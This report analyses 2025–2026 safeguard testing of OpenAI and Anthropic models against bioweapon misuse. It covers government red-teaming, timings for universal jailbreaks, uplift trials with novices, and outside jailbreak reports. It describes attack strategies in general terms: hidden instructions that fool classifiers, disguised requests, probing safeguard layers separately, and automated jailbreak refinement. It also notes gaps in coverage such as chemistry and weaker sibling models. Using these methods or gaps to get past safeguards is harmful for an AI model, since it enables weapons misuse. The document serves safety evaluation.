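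Some of the problems AISI found were faults in the product's configuration rather than errors in a classifier's judgment. These faults let harmful material enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. A laboratory test of the monitor would not reveal them, because in that test every example is given to the monitor. AISI found them by testing the whole product, and OpenAI described that part of the work as especially beneficial.

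According to OpenAI, AISI believed that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end of the most intensive period, developing a universal jailbreak of the full system required sophisticated techniques and set off many flags. OpenAI did not publish the number of flags or the time AISI spent.

The post also mentions more than 5,000 hours of safeguard testing across three campaigns. The two system cards give hours for only three pieces of such work, about 500 in total, so most of the 5,000 hours cannot be matched to a published result.

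CAISI also had early access to ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. The system cards list biological safeguards among the things it tested, but its findings on them are not public. The only findings OpenAI described in detail concern cybersecurity. CAISI discovered two software flaws in ChatGPT agent and combined them with an attack on the model itself. This worked in about half of its attempts and would have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

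### Anthropic's work with the institutes

Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its classifiers, including early prototypes. They tested these before and after the company deployed them on models such as Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. The testers could use configurations ranging from an unprotected model to a fully protected one. They had access to the classifiers' scores, the design of the safeguards, records of known weaknesses, internal reports, and a detailed content policy that listed specific prohibited requests and explained how Anthropic judged the answers. The teams were in daily contact at critical times.

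The institutes found that hidden instructions could make early classifiers miss harmful content, and Anthropic patched that weakness. They also found several ways of disguising harmful requests and answers, including some universal jailbreaks tailored to Anthropic's defences. Anthropic improved its filters to recognise disguised content.

After one universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the underlying weakness, because it decided that blocking this single attack would leave the system open to others of the same kind. It did not describe the new structure. Four months later, Cunningham and colleagues published an exchange classifier, which reads question and answer together. It was a response to similar disguises and may be part of the same effort.

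When Anthropic published its account on 12 September 2025, at least one problem may still have been unresolved. The government testers had built a system that improved attacks automatically, and had recently used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic said it was using the result to strengthen its safeguards, but did not say it had already done so. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

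Anthropic did not say how many jailbreaks the institutes found or how many hours the testing took, and it gave few dates. Readers therefore cannot tell which of these weaknesses existed in the version of the classifiers that protected Opus 4 at launch, or whether later versions took longer to break. The account does show that the institutes found serious problems that Anthropic considered worth redesigning its system to fix.

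### Why inside access helps an attacker

When the system blocks a request or the model declines to answer, an ordinary attacker cannot tell how close the attempt came to succeeding. A tester who can see a classifier's score knows whether a small change made the attempt better or worse. The monitor's written reasoning is even more informative because it shows why the monitor flagged the attempt.

Testers can also attack the layers separately. OpenAI switched off some of its protections for AISI so that the institute could examine others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one attempt in 100 gets past the model's training, one in 100 gets past the monitor, and the two are independent. Someone who sees only whether an answer arrives will need about 10,000 attempts on average to get past both. A tester who can attack each layer alone will need about 200, 100 for each, if the two methods still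 work when combined. The real advantage is probably smaller, since an outsider can sometimes tell a refusal by the model from a block by the monitor.

A model without safeguards gives testers a good answer to compare with the one the jailbreak produced. OpenAI also turned off its system for banning accounts during AISI's tests, so that AISI could continue after failed attempts that would have gotten an ordinary attacker banned.

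For these reasons, an institute is likely to need less time than an equally skilled outsider. But the institutes have small teams with other work, while a popular model has a great many users.

### How long a universal jailbreak takes

AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, after studying more than 30 frontier systems over two years. The report states that AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. These jailbreaks reliably extracted prohibited information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

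The time needed to jailbreak some systems had nevertheless risen sharply. AISI compared two systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier one and more than seven hours on the later one. AISI expected a novice to need far longer.

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), whose team at AISI carries out these attacks, gave further times for 2025 systems. All the times in the table are for experts.

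| What AISI compared | Faster to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse, two systems released six months apart | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Biological misuse, recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, other harmful subjects against biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |

On the earlier system, the expert used a jailbreak that was already public, while on the later system the expert had to invent one. The fortyfold ratio therefore compares the time to copy an attack with the time to create one. This is still an important improvement against novices, but it does not mean that inventing a jailbreak had become forty times harder.

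Davies called expert time a "pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones. The attackers had improved over the same two years, so a constant time would have meant the defences were getting better. The test behind the fortyfold figure measured how often the model complied with harmful requests. AISI cautioned that compliance does not show whether the information was correct or whether a novice could use it.

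AISI did not name the systems, so the seven hours cannot be attributed to Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent or GPT-5. It does not appear to have published a similar comparison since.

AISI attributed the progress to the companies' investment in safeguards, and the uneven results support this. One model took hours to break on biology but minutes on other subjects, a gap that greater intelligence alone would not explain. AISI and Gray Swan also found that models' scores on a science benchmark accounted for only about 10% of the differences in their resistance to attack in a public competition (R² = 0.097). AISI noted that a more capable model can even be easier to attack if it understands a disguised request that a weaker monitor misses.

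### Why it matters that AISI keeps succeeding

The threshold that led to these safeguards concerns novices, so AISI's record matters less if no real attacker has its skills and access. But seven hours of an expert's time is a small obstacle to someone who wants to publish a universal jailbreak for novices to copy.

Many jailbreaks of Anthropic's classifiers had made the model much less accurate, but AISI's own jailbreaks preserved nearly all of its accuracy, so developers cannot assume that the best attacks will make the model's answers worse.

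The repeated successes also suggest that many weaknesses remain, since a few rounds of testing and patching would eventually have fixed them if there were only a handful. AISI found seven universal jailbreaks while testing the safeguards for ChatGPT agent and then another way past every layer of GPT-5's safeguards, and the institutes kept breaking newer versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Davies expected this to continue, with both attacks and defences becoming more sophisticated, and thought developers were "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries.

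AISI still considered better safeguards worthwhile. It expects the cost of building a model with any given ability to keep falling, so eventually some models with that ability will not be well protected. Strong safeguards on the leading models can delay when dangerous help becomes cheap and widely available. AISI calls the time gained an "adaptation buffer", which governments can use to strengthen other defences. On this view, a safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break is more useful than one that takes ten minutes, even though neither is secure.

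### Who decides what to publish

Almost everything known about the government tests of these three models comes from the companies that built them. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, a short statement from September 2025, confirmed that both companies had provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards, but referred readers to the companies' own posts for the results. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), published twelve days later, also referred readers to those posts. FAR.AI's conclusions from its paid tests appear in the system cards as OpenAI's summaries.

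Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since the testers see commercial secrets and working jailbreaks. AISI's 2024 policy, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, said the institute aimed to publish only "a select portion" of its results and would restrict proprietary, sensitive and national security information.

None of these reasons requires AISI to conceal which model took seven hours to break. AISI said it wanted to describe general trends rather than compare particular models or developers, but withholding the names protects the companies with the weakest safeguards. AISI reported that some recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks. Users and other governments cannot tell from its report which systems these were.

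Companies grant access voluntarily and can withdraw it, which gives an institute a reason to avoid publishing findings that would embarrass them, even if nobody asks it to hold back. There is no public evidence that either institute softened its findings. AISI said that it had broken every system it tested, and OpenAI disclosed the jailbreak that was still open when it launched GPT-5. But OpenAI chose to disclose it, and readers have no independent account from which to judge what the companies left out.

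That arrangement was still in place in the summer of 2026. Britain was discussing mandatory testing before release but had not announced it, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. A legal right to test would make AISI less dependent on the companies' goodwill, but the law would also have to settle how much of the results AISI could publish.

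## Trials with human participants

Both companies' thresholds depend on uplift, and measuring it takes a trial with human participants. Benchmarks measure only what a model knows, and jailbreak contests measure only how hard its safeguards are to break. Few companies had run an uplift trial by the summer of 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers and credited only Anthropic with one. OpenAI published its own in the same month.

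Four trials are relevant to the models released in 2025. Anthropic ran two and OpenAI ran one, all using written tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the fourth, which took place in a laboratory.

| Trial | Question | Participants | Time allowed | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's planning trial | Does an unguarded model improve a novice's written plan? | 8 to 10 per group | Up to 2 days | Removed |
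| Anthropic's jailbreak trial | How much of that help does a ready-made jailbreak recover? | 24 | 2 or 3 days | Removed for one group, jailbroken for another |
| OpenAI's quiz | Can a novice get much help from the guarded product? | 33 to 48 per group | 1 hour per quiz | On |
| Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial | Does a model improve a novice's work at the bench? | 153 | 8 weeks | Classifiers off |

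### Planning with an unguarded model

Anthropic recruited novices through two outside firms and gave them up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources. Other groups also had Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4 with the safeguards removed. They could use the models' extended thinking mode and research tool, but got no advice on using them. Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric covering the key steps.

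The internet group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic expressed the gains as ratios to the internet group's score, 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a ratio of 1.53 on the updated rubric. Anthropic had judged from its threat analysis that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that one of 5 or more would add significantly to it.

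Opus 4 was therefore below the lower mark of 2.8, but so close to it that Anthropic still counted the result as a reason for ASL-3. That was sensible for such a small trial. If the internet group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, Opus 4's ratio would have been 2.8. Anthropic gave both groups' scores a margin of 13 points either way but didn't say what kind of margin it was. A rough 95% interval for the ratio is 1.8 to 3.6 if the margin was the standard deviation of individual scores, and 1.4 to 4.4 if it was already a 95% interval. In either case Opus 4 clearly helped, but the trial could not show whether the true ratio was above or below 2.8.

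The upper mark was impossible to reach. *Claude 4 You: Safety and Alignment*, a post on LessWrong, pointed out that five times the baseline score of 25% is 125%. Even a perfect plan would have given a ratio of only 4. The post includes a reply, apparently from Anthropic, conceding that the metric is "a bit weird in the way it caps out". Anthropic also gave an alternative mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but a score of 25% could rise by at most 75 points. Unless the company meant a score of 80%, the trial could show that a model was below the threshold or leave the question open, but it could not show that a model had crossed it.

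Every participant's plan contained critical failures, including those written with Opus 4. Anthropic's later post *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) added that people using the Claude 4 models had made substantially fewer critical errors than the internet group. A plan that earns 63% of the marks still fails if it contains one fatal mistake, so the scores measure progress towards a workable plan rather than the chance of carrying one out. They do show a change since 2023, when a similar experiment found no significant difference between plans written with language models and those written with the internet alone.

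Sonnet 4's result helped to justify leaving that model under the weaker ASL-2 protections. Anthropic had tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one it released, so the ratio of 1.70 may be too low. The error would have to be large to change the decision, since a ratio of 2.8 required a score of 70%, higher than Opus 4's. In February 2026, Sonnet 4 was still the most capable model that Anthropic ran under ASL-2 protections alone.

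### Planning with a ready-made jailbreak

The planning trial involved no safeguards, so it could not show how much they would reduce the model's help. A second trial, which Anthropic described as preliminary, tested this. Its 24 participants had backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, but no experience in biology. They had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus.

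Anthropic divided the participants into three groups of eight. The first had only internet search, and the second had a model without safeguards. The third had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied a jailbreak written by an expert red teamer. Participants in the third group did not have to find or understand the jailbreak, so their situation was similar to that of a novice who has copied one from a public forum. Anthropic considered such novices the most important threat.

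The group with the unguarded model scored significantly higher than the jailbreak group and the internet group, which had similar scores with no statistically significant difference. Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak made the model much less capable, and warned against assuming that all jailbreaks do so.

The trial shows that the jailbroken model was much less helpful than the unguarded one, but it does not show that the jailbroken model was no help at all. With eight people per group, a difference has to be large to be significant, so the gap between the two models was probably large. The lack of a significant difference between the jailbroken model and the internet is weaker evidence, because with groups of this size a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.5 standard deviations. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 13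 points, that would be about 20 points, and the test would miss a 13-point gain from the jailbroken model more than half the time.

Technical problems with the models and the jailbreak tool delayed the jailbreak group, so Anthropic gave its members three days, while the other groups had two. If the extra day more than made up for the delay, it should have raised the group's scores, which makes the lack of improvement more convincing. But faulty software, rather than worse answers, may explain some of the group's poor results. Anthropic reduced this risk by checking that participants could get relevant answers through the tool and helping anyone who reported errors.

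The bigger limitation is that Anthropic tested only one jailbreak. Anthropic argues in its activation report that a jailbreak which greatly weakens the model is unlikely to help an attacker. This trial is the most direct evidence for that, but it does not show how common such jailbreaks are. The jailbreaks that AISI developed against other systems preserved nearly all of the model's accuracy, and a novice who copied one of them might do about as well as the group with the unguarded model.

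### A quiz with the safeguards on

OpenAI tested novices on a pre-release version of ChatGPT agent through the product's ordinary web interface. The company first tried the method on experienced red teamers with no background in biosafety. It then hired contractors from scientific and technical fields other than biology, asked them to spend at least a day getting used to the agent, and gave each of them two one-hour quizzes. They could use search engines but no language model for one quiz, and had the agent for the other.

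Each of the two quizzes had 10 to 15 long-answer questions about making a particular biological agent, a toxin in one and a bacterium in the other. Graders gave partial credit for specific and complete answers. OpenAI reported the average scores with 95% confidence intervals, and the differences in the last column are calculated from those averages.

| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent | Difference |
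|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | 5.8 points ± 9 |
| Bacterium | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.9 points ± 12 |

The group sizes suggest that most people took one subject without the agent and the other with it, so each row compares different people. For independent groups, the margin of a difference is the square root of the sum of the squared margins:

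√(4.3² + 7.9²) ≈ 9.0 and √(7.4² + 9.7²) ≈ 12.2

The agent's effect could thus be anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15 on the toxin quiz, and from a loss of about 13 to a gain of about 11 on the bacterium quiz. Both ranges include zero, but also gains that might matter. A 15-point gain would raise the toxin group's score by a third over what it was without the agent.

In its own analysis, OpenAI tested whether the effect was greater than a benchmark of d = 0.6, whereas most trials test whether an effect is greater than zero. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. Judging from the published intervals, 0.6 corresponds to about 14 points on the toxin quiz and 16 on the bacterium quiz.

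The test gave p-values of 0.95 for the toxin quiz and 0.99 for the bacterium quiz. This means that if the agent's true effect were exactly 0.6, the benchmark, 95% of such trials on the toxin quiz and 99% on the bacterium quiz would show a larger effect than OpenAI observed. The results are good evidence against an effect as large as the benchmark, but not against a smaller one, because OpenAI did not design the trial to detect it.

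OpenAI wrote that the tests were non-significant, "indicating that ChatGPT Agent did not have a large effect". The conclusion is right, but only because the p-values were close to 1. Non-significance alone would not support it, since a p-value of 0.5 is also non-significant and would have meant an observed effect about as large as the benchmark.

The averages may also hide differences between people. On the toxin quiz, the intervals imply that scores varied about twice as much with the agent as without it, so a few people may have gained a lot while others gained nothing or lost time to refusals. The bacterium scores show no such pattern, and the difference on the toxin quiz could be due to chance. Variation between people matters because whether a model crosses a threshold about novices might depend on the few who gain most.

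OpenAI's trial had no group using an agent without safeguards, so it cannot show whether novices gained little because the safeguards worked, because the agent added little beyond what a search engine offers, or because an hour was too short. Anthropic's jailbreak trial had such a group, which makes it more informative about safeguards even though it was much smaller.

The contractors in the quiz were not skilled jailbreakers either, and OpenAI does not describe giving them a jailbreak. Their results are relevant to novices who ask for help or try to get past the safeguards themselves, but are little evidence about someone who has found a working jailbreak online. OpenAI also cited the trial as evidence that users could not easily assemble dangerous knowledge from separate, harmless answers. A one-hour quiz is a weak test of that, because OpenAI expected a real attacker to spend weeks or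 months trying.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Written answers don't test hands-on skill, and Epoch AI thought that trials involving physical work were probably needed to settle how much that skill matters. Anthropic had run a small trial in 2024, in which eight people followed basic laboratory protocols. Anthropic found no sign that Claude helped, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. The company took this as a hint that hands-on skill might be less of an obstacle than many believed. By then it was helping to fund a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, together with the non-profit Sentinel Bio.

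Both organisations funded the trial by Hong and colleagues, most of whom work at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. The trial ran from June to August 2025 with 153 participants, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. All participants first had four hours of training in using the models. The assessors did not know who had used the models in the trial.

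The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. Using harmless materials, they worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions. Participants had to find a method, choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and do the work without help from staff. They could try each task as often as they liked.

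Participants with access to AI could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 and o3 from the start and GPT-5 for the last two weeks. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial tested the assumption behind the safeguards, that a model without them would make a novice much more capable. It did not test the safeguards themselves.

The main outcome was success at all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with access to models completed all three, compared with five without. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the group with models did better. The percentages for pipetting and the last three tasks are derived from the ratios and differences in the paper.

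| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Pipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| DNA assembly | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

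None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (p = 0.059), and the difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%, p = 0.025). That comparison is less reliable because it excludes people who dropped out, and the model may have influenced who stayed. The researchers also tested several outcomes without adjusting for the greater chance of a false positive.

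Far fewer people succeeded than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, and specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success at the central tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial was more informative about absolute differences than relative ones. The 95% interval for the difference in success at the central tasks runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet to 6.9 in favour of the models. This excludes the 15-point gap that the forecasters predicted and the larger one that the researchers planned for. It doesn't exclude a doubling of the success rate, since a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would fit within it. Doubling the number of novices capable of making a weapon that could kill thousands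 would be a serious change.

Hong and colleagues also fitted one statistical model to all five tasks, allowing for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that language models make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

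People using the models also got further through the tasks and completed cell culture about six days sooner. They had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, the exception being the final step of DNA assembly. On each of the four main tasks, the estimated probability that the models helped people progress was between 81% and 96%.

DNA assembly shows one reason the help did not lead to more finished work. Participants had to choose the right fragments and reagents, and the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. Novices may not notice such errors or know what to ask next. People using the models requested materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested correct ones at similar rates.

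Participants with models thought the models less helpful in the eighth week than in the second, while those without had grown more confident that a model would have helped them. Both groups most often named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to put into words. Two in five people with models never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and those who used the models most were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. More practice might still have taught them to get more from the models.

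### From a written plan to the bench

The trials consistently show that a model without safeguards helps novices plan on paper. Anthropic found a large gain in both of the trials that measured this. Neither trial with active safeguards found a clear gain, although only Anthropic's shows that there was a gain for the safeguards to remove. In the laboratory, models without safeguards seem to have helped a little, but much less than the planning scores would suggest. Model quality is unlikely to explain the difference, because Opus 4 was available in both the planning trial and the laboratory.

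Grading explains part of the difference between the scores for written plans and the laboratory results. A rubric gives marks for each correct step, so a good plan with a fatal error still scores well, whereas in a laboratory one error can end the attempt. The Opus 4 users' average of 63% and their critical failures are both consistent with the laboratory results, in which people with models got further but did not finish more often.

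The time allowed probably matters too. The internet group in the planning trial had two days to learn an unfamiliar subject, so having a model that could explain it quickly was a great advantage. Over eight weeks, people without a model could find much of the same information themselves. If so, a model mainly saves time, which matters less to an attacker who has months.

In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues' upper estimate for a typical task was 2.62, just below Anthropic's limit of 2.8. Anthropic derived that limit from an analysis of real-world risk and applied it to written plans as a precaution. The comparison is loose, because one figure measures a success rate and the other a rubric score, but it suggests that a novice who got past the safeguards in mid-2025 would have gained less than the planning trial alone implied.

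Hong and colleagues' result does not show that the safeguards were unnecessary. They warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate, because newer models make fewer errors and people are learning to use them better. In 2025, more than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, a task that supposedly depends on learning from a mentor. The need for hands-on skill may therefore be a weaker barrier to misuse than sceptics hope, with or without a model.

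The two kinds of trial also covered different parts of the work. Anthropic's participants had to plan how to acquire a pathogen. The laboratory trial supplied the materials and equipment, and did not require anyone to combine the separate tasks into one project. A model might help most with obtaining supplies, setting up a laboratory and deciding what to do next, which are problems of information and planning. None of the four trials tested whether a novice could actually do those things with a model's advice.

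## Independent tests after launch and what the safeguards did not cover

Outsiders also tested the released models without being invited by the companies. They used the ordinary products with no special access, as a real attacker would, but they often did not know which subjects and models the heightened safeguards covered. When a test produced dangerous content, either the safeguards had failed or the company had chosen not to apply them to that subject or model.

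### Claude Opus 4 and chemical weapons

Soon after the launch of Opus 4, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI announced that a team there had got past the new classifiers. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Gleave's account in *Claude 4 You* and wrote that the test took six hours. A simple trick at the start of a conversation defeated the input filter, which flagged none of the team's later questions. The output filter stopped so little that the team at first thought there wasn't one. OpenAI later hired FAR.AI to test OpenAI's own safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #56* (2025) reported that one researcher had obtained more than 15 pages of instructions for making a chemical weapon, and said this suggested that the ASL-3 protections might be insufficient.

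The classifiers did not cover chemical weapons. In a footnote to its launch announcement, quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Claude 4 You*, Anthropic explained that the measures at first covered only biological weapons because it believed these made up "the vast majority of the risk". Another reader found the footnote in the earliest archived copies of the announcement, so Anthropic probably did not add it in response to the attacks.

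The limited scope would explain why the output filter did so little. The input filter seemed to react to chemical questions until the team found a trick to get past it, so the test is weak evidence that similar tricks might work in biology.

FAR.AI's mistake was easy to make because the main text of Anthropic's announcement said that the measures focused on CBRN weapons and that the classifiers had been trained on CBRN-related examples. Only the footnote narrowed this to biology. FAR.AI later acknowledged that it had missed the footnote. It added that it had since found a general method that also worked against the biological filters, and that the weakness had been fixed after it reported it. By its account, finding the method took roughly 40 hours of work, close to the 50 hours that the winners of Anthropic's public challenge averaged.

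### NBC News's tests of OpenAI's models

NBC News reported in *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) that one simple jailbreak, used on several OpenAI models, produced hundreds of answers about explosives and about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Abdullahi (2025), in *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions*, saw a gap between OpenAI's stated safety goals and its models' resistance to deliberate misuse. The gap varied widely between models.

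| Model | Harmful requests answered | Coverage by OpenAI's biological monitor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 20 | Reasoning model covered, no stated coverage for the fast model |
| GPT-5-mini | 49% | Reasoning version covered, no stated coverage for the fast version |
| o4-mini | 93% | Released before OpenAI classed any model as High |
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | 243 of 250 (97.2%) | None once a user has downloaded the weights |

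NBC News gave no separate figures for biology, so none of these percentages measures how well the biological safeguards worked. Twenty refusals are also compatible with a jailbreak success rate of up to about 14%. The latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok all declined a set of questions about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. This shows that one jailbreak did not work on them, but it is little evidence of how well they resist others.

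The result for GPT-5-mini is the hardest to interpret because NBC News did not specify which small version of GPT-5 it had tested. OpenAI made two, one fast and one that reasons, and ChatGPT switched users to a small version once they reached a usage limit. OpenAI said it ran its biological monitor on all traffic to gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini, but did not say this about the fast models or the still smaller gpt-5-thinking-nano. If NBC News tested the fast version, the test probably fell outside the heightened safeguards, but if it tested the reasoning version, any detailed biological answers had got past the monitor.

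OpenAI's results weakly favour the first explanation. When it tested model training alone, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave unsafe answers to 6.4% of the biosafety experts' prompts, a lower rate than the full-sized model's. But NBC News used a different jailbreak and asked about many subjects besides biology, so its rate is not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

The failure of o4-mini is easier to explain, because its release in April 2025 did not depend on the High safeguards, although OpenAI told NBC News that the model had passed its "most rigorous safety program" beforehand. o4-mini was still available in ChatGPT when NBC News ran its tests, so some users could choose between a model that refused every time and o4-mini, which nearly always complied.

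A model can comply with a request without giving useful help. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed ten of gpt-oss-120b's answers about biological weapons for NBC News. She found that individual steps often appeared correct, but they seemed to come from different sources and were unlikely to work as a complete set of instructions. The novices' plans in Anthropic's trial had a similar weakness.

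### Other attacks

For several other reports, it also matters what the tester attacked. In August 2025 the security company NeuralTrust got GPT-5 to explain how to make a simple incendiary device, according to the OECD's *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* (2025). This was a failure of GPT-5's general safety training but did not involve biology.

AIM Intelligence, a company in Seoul, later announced that it had bypassed the safeguards of Claude Opus 4.6 within 30 minutes and obtained instructions for chemical and biological weapons, according to CIO Influence's *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes*. Biological weapons are a subject the safeguards are meant to cover, so this would be a serious failure if the biological answers were detailed and correct. But AIM Intelligence works in AI security and benefits from such announcements, so the claim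 deserves little weight unless outside experts confirm the quality of the answers.

In 2026, FAR.AI ran a more systematic comparison, estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI tried. By its estimate, an attacker could spend up to $14,000 on either model without finding a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI did jailbreak Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, at costs that differed by a factor of more than 100. The result for the two stronger models is encouraging, but it does not rule out a jailbreak by a well-funded attacker who spends more than $14,000.

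### Where the heightened safeguards stopped

OpenAI's strongest filters also did not cover chemistry. OpenAI classed its models as High in a combined biological and chemical category, but its reasoning monitor checked only conversations about biology, which it considered the more severe danger. For purely chemical requests, OpenAI therefore relied mainly on the model's training and its general rules. Both companies' thresholds include chemical weapons, so each company used weaker protections for part of the danger it had defined.

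Anthropic also acknowledged that its safeguards gave less protection against biological threats that followed a different route from the ones it had studied, or that needed only a little help from a model. It considered both kinds less likely than the long projects it had planned for. It argued that the RSP did not require it to block every path to harm, and that very restrictive measures could have drawbacks that outweighed their benefits and draw effort away from other safety work.

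Because of this focus on long projects, stopping narrow jailbreaks and short exchanges was not Anthropic's main aim. Its classifiers still try to block every prohibited use, even brief ones, but Anthropic conceded that if a short exchange were enough, it would be harder to be confident that the risk had fallen.

The new classifiers also did not cover Claude Sonnet 4, because Anthropic had judged it weak enough for ASL-2. Mowshowitz suggested that users annoyed by false alarms on Opus 4 switch to Sonnet 4.

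An attacker could use Sonnet 4 instead of Opus 4. In Anthropic's planning trial, Sonnet 4 without safeguards added 17 points to novices' scores and Opus 4 without safeguards added 38, so Sonnet 4 provided about 45% of the gain. The attacker would still have to get past Sonnet 4's refusal training, but Anthropic said effective public jailbreaks were common for models protected only by such training. The trial was small, so 45% is only a rough estimate of how much help remained available.

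OpenAI made a similar distinction within the GPT-5 family. It lowered GPT-5's risk rating after launch, in the autumn of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*.

When people reached a model through another company's systems, the safeguards still applied, but the developer had less control over access. OpenAI's main difficulty with its API was distinguishing malicious developers from innocent developers whose users were malicious. Anthropic reported that its real-time classifiers and exemption rules were the same everywhere, including on partners' systems. It said that offline monitoring and work to fix jailbreaks also covered every environment, but with "some technical implementation differences". Anthropic kept the details internal for confidentiality, so outsiders cannot judge whether those differences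 matter. It also committed to reassessing the safeguards before offering any new kind of access that might weaken them, such as fine-tuning, in which customers train a model further on their own data.

### An open-weight release in the same week

On 5 August 2025, two days before it launched GPT-5, OpenAI released the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger runs on a single data-centre graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller on a machine with as little as 16 GB.

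OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that once the weights are public, OpenAI cannot add further protections or revoke access. Most of the system it built for GPT-5 depends on being able to do both. When the models run on someone else's computer, OpenAI cannot monitor the answers, ban accounts or fix jailbreaks. OpenAI advised developers who use the models in products to add their own safeguards, but a person who wants a weapon will not add them.

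The only protections that stay with the weights after release are those OpenAI built in through training. These include the models' tendency to refuse dangerous requests and any gaps in their knowledge created by filtering hazardous biology out of the training data. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested how long these protections would last against an expert attacker. They acted as a skilled group that could spend at least a million dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

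Researchers first trained gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without a loss of general ability. They then tried to make it as good as possible at biology by training it further on relevant problems and having it practice searching the web. Testing the released model alone would have shown only how it behaves before anyone tampers with it.

The additional training improved many scores, but the model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On OpenAI's four internal biology tests, it beat a helpful-only version of o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and scored lower on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about the same as o3 on average. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model did not improve results further.

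Filtering the training data seems to have made little difference. OpenAI had roughly halved the material from several biological datasets, but gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. Wallace and colleagues saw a possible upside, that attackers might gain little by putting the missing material back.

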